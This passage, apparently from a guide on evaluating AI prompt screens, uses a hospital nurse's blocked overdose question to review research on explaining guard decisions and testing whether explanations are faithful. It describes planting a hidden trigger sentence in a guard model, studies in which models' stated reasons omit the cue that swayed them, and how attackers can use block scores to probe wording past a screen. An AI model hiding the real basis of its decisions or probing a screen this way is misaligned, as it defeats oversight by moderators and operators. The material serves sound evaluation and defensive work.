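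Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while general descriptions saved no time. Neither kind changed accuracy significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred structured explanations. For the general descriptions, 80% said they looked at them only when in doubt, and 12% ignored them.

The crowdworkers in *BIASX* instead slowed down, from a median of 10.6 seconds per post to about 15 with full explanations. They slowed nearly as much when they saw only the targeted group, which takes a second to read, and more of them found the task mentally demanding in that condition. A bare category code may affect the hospital's moderators in the same way, by giving them something to puzzle over without helping them decide.

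The difference between the studies may be due to experience, since Snapchat's moderators knew their policy well. Calabrese and colleagues also made 80% of the explanations correct, and took the correct ones from human annotations because the best model available at the time was too inaccurate. A hospital can't assume that its guard's evidence phrases are that good.

Security analysts' work is closer to prompt screening, since they also check automated alerts that are often false. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the system's recommendation, for example that an alert would have had lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats. The combined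 version showed a confidence bar first and more detail on request.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Average time | Trust score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 s | 54.2 |
| Rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 71.4 |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 s | 77.9 |

Participants worked fastest with rationales but judged less accurately than with counterfactuals, which took the most time and mental effort. Less experienced participants tended to accept rationales uncritically. Each accuracy figure is based on only 96 judgements. No group worked without explanations, so the study can't show that any of the four types was better than none.

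Rajhans calls the last column "trust calibration", but the scale measures how much people trusted the system. Calibrated trust would be high when the system was right and low when it was wrong, and an average can't show that difference. Trust rose with accuracy in this study, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict could raise trust and lower accuracy.

For the nurse's prompt, a counterfactual explanation might be "Without the word 'overdose', the score would be 0.40". The figure comes from the invented masking test earlier. A moderator would learn more from this explanation than from the rationale, because it suggests that the guard reacted to one word. The hospital can also produce it by running the guard again with that word masked, without asking a model for an explanation.

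Another option is to give reviewers evidence instead of a verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security operations center that collects information from several systems and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the decision. A similar tool at the hospital could show reviewers the nurse's role, her ward and her previous messages. Her question was routine, and this context would help reviewers decide the appeal more than another explanation of her words would.

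The need for context is also the main reason to be careful with results from social-media moderation. A moderator can often judge a post from its text, but whether a prompt is harmful can depend on who is asking and what the model would answer. Harmful items were also far more common in some of these experiments. About 90% of the posts in the Snapchat study broke the policy, so a moderator who trusted every flag would usually have been right. A moderator who did the same at the hospital would wrongly uphold more than two thirds of its blocks.

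### The user whose prompt is blocked

If the nurse saw the full log entry, she could easily conclude that the hospital forbids questions about overdoses. She might then stop using the assistant for them, although the hospital may have no such rule and the guard may have misclassified her wording. She could also take the evidence phrases as the words she needs to change. If the screen highlighted only "single dose", which barely affected the score in the invented masking test, she would change it and be blocked again.

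Some products show users much less than this by default. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* documents a plugin connecting Lakera's screen to software that routes traffic between applications and AI models. A blocked user gets the message "Request blocked by Lakera Guard" in the same format as a normal model reply, and the details from each detector go to the operator's logs. An operator can add the detector's name and confidence level to the message, but Apache APISIX recommends leaving this setting off because it can expose details of the security policy.

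The concern is reasonable, because someone trying to get a harmful request past the screen can use a category to learn which check stopped it and a score to learn whether a new wording came closer to passing. A generic message shows only that the attempt failed. That still helps someone who can keep trying, so withholding details probably slows such people down more than it stops them. It also leaves harmless users without an explanation. The hospital could reasonably tell its staff more than a public chatbot's operator tells anonymous users, because the staff are logged in and accountable to their employer.

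People seem to prefer refusals that give a reason. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated chatbot responses to requests while imagining a harmless or malicious motive. They rated refusals with an explanation higher than flat refusals, especially for transparency. They liked full answers most, followed by "partial compliance", a vague answer that gives general information without mentioning a refusal. Partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

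Partial compliance would serve the nurse poorly. She needs a number and a time for the blood test, and a vague answer that looked complete could lead her to think no more specific guidance existed. High ratings show that people found a response pleasant or acceptable, but they don't show that it met their needs. A screen that runs before the model also can't write a vague answer itself, so the operator would have to pass the prompt to a model with instructions to be vague.

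Reasons may also stop helping when blocks are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses from an AI. Adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they were common, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

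These refusals were for lack of information, not for safety, and people may react differently when a refusal implies they may want to cause harm. But if the result also holds for safety refusals, a nurse on a toxicology ward who asks about overdoses every day would get little comfort from the hospital's explanations of why her questions were blocked, and would benefit more from fewer false alarms.

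Neither experiment measured whether reasons helped people rephrase a request or win an appeal, which require different information. To rephrase her question, the nurse needs to know what affected the score, so an unfaithful reason could waste her time. To appeal, she needs to know which policy the hospital thinks she broke and how a moderator can find her case. The default message from Apache APISIX gives her neither. Lakera's identifier for the request is logged but not included in the message, so she has no reference number to quote.

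## How to test whether explanations track the real basis of a decision

Before the hospital tells the nurse which words to change, it needs evidence that its guard's explanations are accurate. An ordinary log entry can't provide this evidence because nobody knows the true cause of the block, so the explanation can't be checked. A tester can instead create blocks whose cause is known.

### Planting a known cause

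Suppose the hospital trains a copy of its guard to block any prompt that ends with "Sent from ward tablet 4". The sentence is harmless, so a guard that blocks because of it is making a mistake with a known cause. The test has four steps:

1. Add harmless prompts that end with the sentence to the copy's training data, and label them "unsafe".
2. Check that the copy still judges prompts without the sentence about as well as the original guard does.
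3. Run the copy on new harmless prompts with and without the sentence. Keep the prompts that it blocks with the sentence and allows without it.
4. Count how many explanations of those blocks give the sentence as a reason.

In this invented case, 500 verdicts flip when the hospital removes the sentence, and 60 of the 500 explanations mention it, so the disclosure rate is 12%. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%. In the other 88% of these blocks, a moderator reading the explanation would not learn that the sentence decided the verdict.

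Even the 12% may be an overestimate, because rationales often repeat parts of the prompt. The hospital should give the same prompts to the original guard, which doesn't react to the sentence. If 8% of the original guard's explanations also mention the tablet, most of the 12% is probably repetition. A second check uses a placebo sentence, such as "Typed during the night shift", which appears equally often with both labels in the training data. If explanations cite the night shift as often as the tablet, they don't distinguish a real cause from an irrelevant detail.

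False reports can be as much of a problem as omissions. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, planted seven hidden behaviours in language models. An existing method for making models describe such behaviours missed some of them and consistently produced descriptions of the wrong behaviour instead.

The tester also has to decide what counts as disclosure. "The user, writing from a ward tablet, asks about an overdose" mentions the cue but doesn't give it as a reason for the decision. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a loose criterion: when the cue is a Stanford professor's opinion, any reference to a professor or academic authority counts. A hospital that wants to know whether moderators would learn the cause of a block should use a stricter criterion and have people check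 a sample of the classifications.

Reasoning guards need extra care in the first step. The guard learns to disclose the cue if the rationales in the new training examples cite the tablet, or to hide it if they cite an invented safety concern. Either way, the test would measure what the tester taught the guard to write. A cleaner approach is to reward the guard only for its verdict and let it write its own rationale, as in the second stage of GuardReasoner's training.

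A low disclosure rate is strong evidence that the guard's explanations can omit a decisive cause and still look normal. A high rate is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, because a planted sentence is easier to name than a learned reaction to a word. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on tests with planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

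### Planted-cue tests on classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran this test on tools that highlight words. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They added 20% more examples to each set, in which artificial words determined the label. In the simplest version, one word meant "toxic" and another meant "not toxic". In a harder version, the order of two words determined the label.

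They then confirmed that the models used these words. On test examples where only the planted words predicted the label, models trained with those words were right almost 100% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained without them. A faithful ranking should therefore put the planted words at the top. The table shows how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top for the toxicity data. BERT is a small encoder, and the LSTM is an older type of network.

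| Highlighting method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 100% | 37% | 56% |
| Gradient times input | 41% | 47% | 100% | 88% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100% | 78% | 100% | 66% |

The best method for one model was the worst for the other, even on the same data. A vendor therefore can't show that its highlights are faithful by citing a method's results on a different model. LIME found every planted word when the label depended on a single word but missed many when it depended on two, so the single-word test was too easy for it. These results come from one training run per model, but most of the differences are large.

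### Planted-cue tests on language models

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested models in a role closer to a guard's. Six language models each chose the better of two responses and gave a short reason. The researchers labelled one response as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. Here are the results for five of the models:

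| Judge | Verdict shift, factual answers | Reasons that mention the date | Verdict shift, stories | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32% | 57% | 29% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

The sixth model, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71% on stories and never mentioned the date.

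The zeros are the clearest result, since the date swayed many verdicts but never appeared in the reasons. Qwen3's 57% is harder to interpret because it covers all verdicts, including those the date didn't change, so it isn't a disclosure rate in the same sense as the hospital's 12%. The shifts may also be too low. The paper defines them as the share of verdicts that change, but the table reports the net change in how often a judge picked the first response, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

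Gemma's disclosure rate fell from 46% on factual answers to zero on stories, although the date influenced its verdicts about as much in both. A guard's disclosure rate on self-harm prompts may likewise be a poor predictor of its rate on prompt injection, so the hospital should put its cue in several kinds of prompt.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found that models also rarely acknowledged a cue when they explained an answer afterwards. The cue was a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Across 2,116 multiple-choice questions, it made three small models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. Young found much higher rates, 40% to 90%, in reasoning written before the answer, though the models and cues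 also differed.

Eftekharizadeh warns that a cue missing from an explanation may still have influenced how the model wrote it. Whether it did matters to researchers studying how models produce explanations, but in either case a moderator reading the explanation doesn't learn about the cue.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose for 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences, such as caring a lot about ceiling height in a flat and disliking natural light. The training data contained only the choices, not the preferences. When asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at about 0.5. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75, including for people whose preferences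 had not appeared in those examples.

Common sense can't explain the result, because the original models' answers had almost no correlation with the planted weights. But the models only had to rate a handful of listed attributes, which is easier than identifying the relevant factor unaided, as a guard must. A hospital could test its guard on the easier task by asking how much particular words or sentences mattered, then comparing the answers with the measured effects.

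There seems to be no published planted-cue test of a guard model. Islam and Surdeanu report that earlier guards with explanations came without any evaluation of faithfulness, and Islam and colleagues say the same of reasoning guards in general. Both papers test their own guards by masking words instead. A planted cue would be a demanding test for Islam and Surdeanu's guard because its highlighter learned to mark incriminating words. The highlighter would probably leave "Sent from ward tablet 4" unmarked even if that sentence decided the verdict.

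### Changing one factor at a time

A planted cue tests the explanation method, but the hospital also wants to know what caused the nurse's block. It can investigate with minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in one respect. The tester first writes down what the explanation implies about each edit, then runs the guard. These scores are invented:

| Version of the nurse's question | Risk score |
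|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 |
| "an overdose" replaced by "a toxic amount" | 0.42 |
| "paracetamol" replaced by "ibuprofen" | 0.92 |
| "I am the nurse in charge" added | 0.91 |

The rationale attributes the score to the information she asked for. She would be asking for the same information if she wrote "a toxic amount", so the score should hardly change, but it falls by 0.51. The rationale leaves out this effect of her wording. The last row shows that her role made almost no difference to the score, so a moderator shouldn't assume that it was a major factor.

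The hospital also needs pairs whose correct verdicts differ, such as the same question asked by a nurse and by someone in crisis. Without them, a guard that ignored all context would appear to perform well because its verdicts would be consistent.

Some guards give different verdicts on repeated runs, so each version needs several runs. Karvonen and colleagues sample 30 responses per version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. An AI agent proposes and runs 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, at a total cost of about $1 to $2. The hospital could easily afford this for a sample of its appeals.

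An edit can change more than the tester intended. To limit this, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses one language model to write the edit, a program to check that the feature is gone, and a second language model to check that the meaning relevant to the label is unchanged. It then measures how much the classifier's probability changes between the original and edited text. Of ten suspicious patterns in one training set, nine affected BERT's predictions but only six affected those of a related model, RoBERTa. Finding a pattern in a guard's training data is therefore a reason to test whether the guard uses it, but doesn't prove that it does.

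If the guard returns only a verdict, the tester can count how many verdicts an edit changes in each direction. Suppose an edit turns 30 blocks into passes and 8 passes into blocks. If the edit had no systematic effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses this comparison, called McNemar's test, to find factors that influence models' hiring, loan and admission decisions without appearing in most of their explanations. It also applies a stricter standard when it tests many factors, because 50 edits with no effect would produce about two or three "significant" results at the usual 5% level.

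Like masking, minimal pairs can miss causes that substitute for each other, so the tester should also change suspected causes together.

### Asking readers to predict the next verdict

If an explanation accurately describes how a guard decides, it should help a reader predict the guard's verdict on a slightly different prompt. In a reader-prediction test, one group sees the original prompt, the verdict and an edited prompt, and predicts the new verdict. A second group makes the same prediction but also sees the explanation. The tester then runs the guard on the edited prompt to check the predictions.

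Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise readers' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they close 30% of the gap to 100%, or 9 of 30 points. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and used five other language models as the readers. Explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points and closed 11% to 37% of the gap, depending on which model wrote them.

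The same study found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. In one example, swerving a car would save four men but kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations can therefore improve predictions on average even when a substantial minority of them would mislead a moderator.

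Explanations from the model that made the decision helped readers more than explanations of the same answer from other models, even stronger ones. The hospital could run the same comparison on its guard by asking an unrelated chatbot to justify each of the guard's verdicts. If those justifications help readers just as much as the guard's own, the guard's rationales probably contain good reasoning about the prompt but no special information about the guard.

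People may benefit much less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to edited questions. When participants saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That gain is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 in each condition and could easily be chance. Participants saw each case first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the case a second time.

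In the same study, a broader set of explanations raised a stronger language model's accuracy by about 15 points and a weaker one's by about 30. If moderators will read the explanations, they should be the ones who take the test. The hospital should also record their confidence, because explanations that raise confidence without raising accuracy could make reviews worse.

The choice of edits strongly affects the result. Readers can predict the verdict without the explanation if an edit is trivial, and they have to guess what information the guard has if the edit is too large. Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial edits by choosing real cases that differ in at most two features. The hospital could do the same by pairing similar questions from its logs.

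A good result shows that explanations help predict behaviour, but not that they describe the process behind it. For example, the rationale "this request concerns self-harm" could help readers predict many blocks even if the guard was reacting only to a few words associated with self-harm.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model's decision should change when the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues based two checks for image classifiers on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trained a model on randomly assigned labels. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods produced very similar highlights for the trained and the randomised models. Those highlights depended mostly on the image. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method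 that kept outlining a bird as more of the model's weights became random.

Results on text are more limited. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that one gradient-based method produced fairly different highlights for BERT after the weights were scrambled. That is the desired result, but it shows only that the highlights depend on the weights in some way, so the method could still highlight the wrong words.

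A guard's result on this test depends on which part the tester scrambles. In Islam and Surdeanu's guard, scrambling the shared encoder would disrupt both the verdict and the highlights, so the guard would pass easily. Scrambling only the verdict component would make the verdicts meaningless but leave the highlights unchanged, because the highlighter never uses that component. This would show that the highlights can't reflect anything that happens in the last stage of the decision.

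Randomizing a language model's weights doesn't test whether its written rationales are faithful, because the model then produces gibberish whether or not the original rationale was faithful. A tester could instead change only the internal states behind the verdict and check whether the rationale changes too. LR-GUARD would suit this test because Islam and colleagues trained the same internal states to support both its verdict and its reconstructed reasoning.

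Tests on internal states need their own controls. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found an internal pattern that predicted the planted cue almost perfectly. Altering that pattern changed the model's word probabilities when it began to explain its answer, but a pattern fitted to scrambled cue labels produced an effect 61% to 76% as large. Most of the effect is therefore not evidence that the explanation drew on the cue.

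### What a tester can do without the model's weights

Customers of a commercial screen can run many of these tests by sending it prompts. They can't scramble its weights, and they can plant a cause through training only if the vendor lets them train the model. Plunkett and colleagues planted causes in GPT-4o through OpenAI's training service, without access to the model's weights.

| Test | Access needed |
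|---|---|
| Planted cause, by training | The weights or a vendor's training service |
| Cue added to the prompt | An API that returns explanations |
| Minimal pairs and masking | An API, preferably one that returns scores |
| Reader prediction | An API that returns explanations |
| Randomisation checks | The weights |
| Probes and changes to internal states | The weights |

A customer who can't train the guard can look for a harmless cue that already sways it and count how often its explanations mention that cue. This is slower, since the customer has to find the cue first, but it tests the product the hospital uses.

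Access to a model's internals also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions, but none helped it predict which prompt edits would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. For the nurse's prompt, running the edited version would be simpler and more reliable.

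### Testing scores on real traffic

Explanation tests don't show whether the score of 0.93 is accurate. To check that, the hospital needs a random sample of its own traffic that includes prompts the screen allowed. If it reviews only blocked prompts, it can estimate the share of blocks that are wrong, but not how many harmful prompts get through or what share of harmless prompts the screen blocks. Benchmarks are usually meant for comparing models. Hu found that the ranking of models by F1 was already stable with about 100 items per benchmark. That is too few to measure rare errors in a hospital.

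Misses are especially hard to measure. In the hospital's earlier table, the screen flagged 288 of 10,000 prompts, and 10 of the other 9,712 were harmful. Suppose the hospital labels all the flagged prompts and a random 2,000 of the others, and finds 90 harmful prompts among the flagged and 2 in the random sample. Scaling up the 2 gives the correct estimate of about 10 misses, but the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 35, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 28%. The hospital can narrow the interval by labelling more of the unflagged prompts with relatively high scores, as long as it weights the results to reflect how it chose the prompts.

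At least three annotators should label each prompt independently under the hospital's own policy, without seeing the score or the explanation, since either could sway them. The hospital should keep every vote, because a prompt that divides clinicians two to one is different from one on which they all agree. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items from the benchmark, and both agreed closely with the original labels. This is a sensible check on how Hu converted the benchmarks' labels, but it can't show whether clinicians would agree with them.

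Labelling errors matter more when the error rate being measured is very small. A sample of 3,000 prompts at 1% prevalence contains about 30 harmful ones. If annotators mislabel one of these as harmless and the screen flags it, the flag will look like a false alarm. Evaluators should therefore recheck every apparent false alarm, and also some of the flags that seemed correct, so that corrections can raise the false-alarm count as well as lower it.

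With enough labels, the hospital can compare scores with outcomes across the whole scale and compute the expected calibration error (ECE). It should also report results separately for groups such as languages and wards, because a good overall rate could hide constant blocking in the toxicology ward.

Both kinds of test need repeating whenever the guard, its policy or the formula for its score changes. The accuracy of the guard's verdicts alone may not reveal a change in its explanations. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeats Plunkett and colleagues' experiment and compares one model at two stages of training. From the earlier stage to the later one, the model improved modestly at the task, but its self-reports became much more accurate, although the training included no self-reports. An update to a guard could also make its explanations worse without visibly changing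 its verdicts. Using a fixed set of prompts makes versions comparable, and a fresh sample shows whether users' prompts have changed.

### How many prompts a claim needs

Suppose a vendor claims that its screen blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of finding no false alarms in n harmless prompts would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is 2,995. If the hospital tests about 3,000 harmless prompts and finds no false alarms, it can claim a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. When a test finds no false alarms, dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at that confidence level.

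Each false alarm raises the number required:

| False alarms found | Harmless prompts needed to claim a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The hospital has to choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps adding prompts until the numbers look good, it will too often approve a screen that doesn't meet the standard.

A good screen can also easily fail a test on 3,000 prompts. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms. With 10,500 prompts and up to five false alarms allowed, the same screen would pass about 57% of the time.

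The calculation applies to each group separately. If the 3,000 prompts include 60 from the toxicology ward, finding no false alarms among those 60 shows only that the ward's false-alarm rate is below about 5%. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Three thousand prompts from 30 nurses, many of whom repeat questions, contain less information than 3,000 from different people.

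### Matching claims to evidence

The evidence that vendors offer often supports a narrower claim than the one they make. A hospital can use this table when it evaluates a product:

| Vendor's claim | Evidence it requires | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance of harm" | Many labelled prompts with scores near 0.93 from the customer's traffic, about 93% of them harmful under the customer's policy | A low ECE on a balanced benchmark |
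| "We block fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts" | No false alarms in about 3,000 randomly chosen harmless prompts, or a larger sample with a few | No false alarms in a few hundred prompts |
| "We catch 90% of harmful prompts" | A labelled sample that includes unflagged prompts, with an interval, plus tests by people who adapt to the screen | Recall on a fixed set of attacks |
| "It works equally well for everyone" | Error rates for each group, with enough prompts in each | A good overall average |
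| "The reason code names the rule that the prompt broke" | Agreement with annotators' categories on flagged prompts | Accurate safe/unsafe verdicts |
| "The highlighted words caused the block" | A larger effect from removing them than from removing comparable words, and success in a planted-cue test on the same guard | Agreement with words that people or another model chose |
| "The rationale shows how the guard decided" | A high disclosure rate for planted causes, few false reports, and correct predictions about minimal pairs | A convincing rationale that agrees with the verdict |
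| "Explanations help your moderators" | Better decisions than a group without explanations, including on cases where the guard is wrong | Higher trust, confidence or satisfaction |
| "The update won't affect you" | The same tests on the old and new versions, plus a fresh sample of traffic | Unchanged benchmark accuracy |
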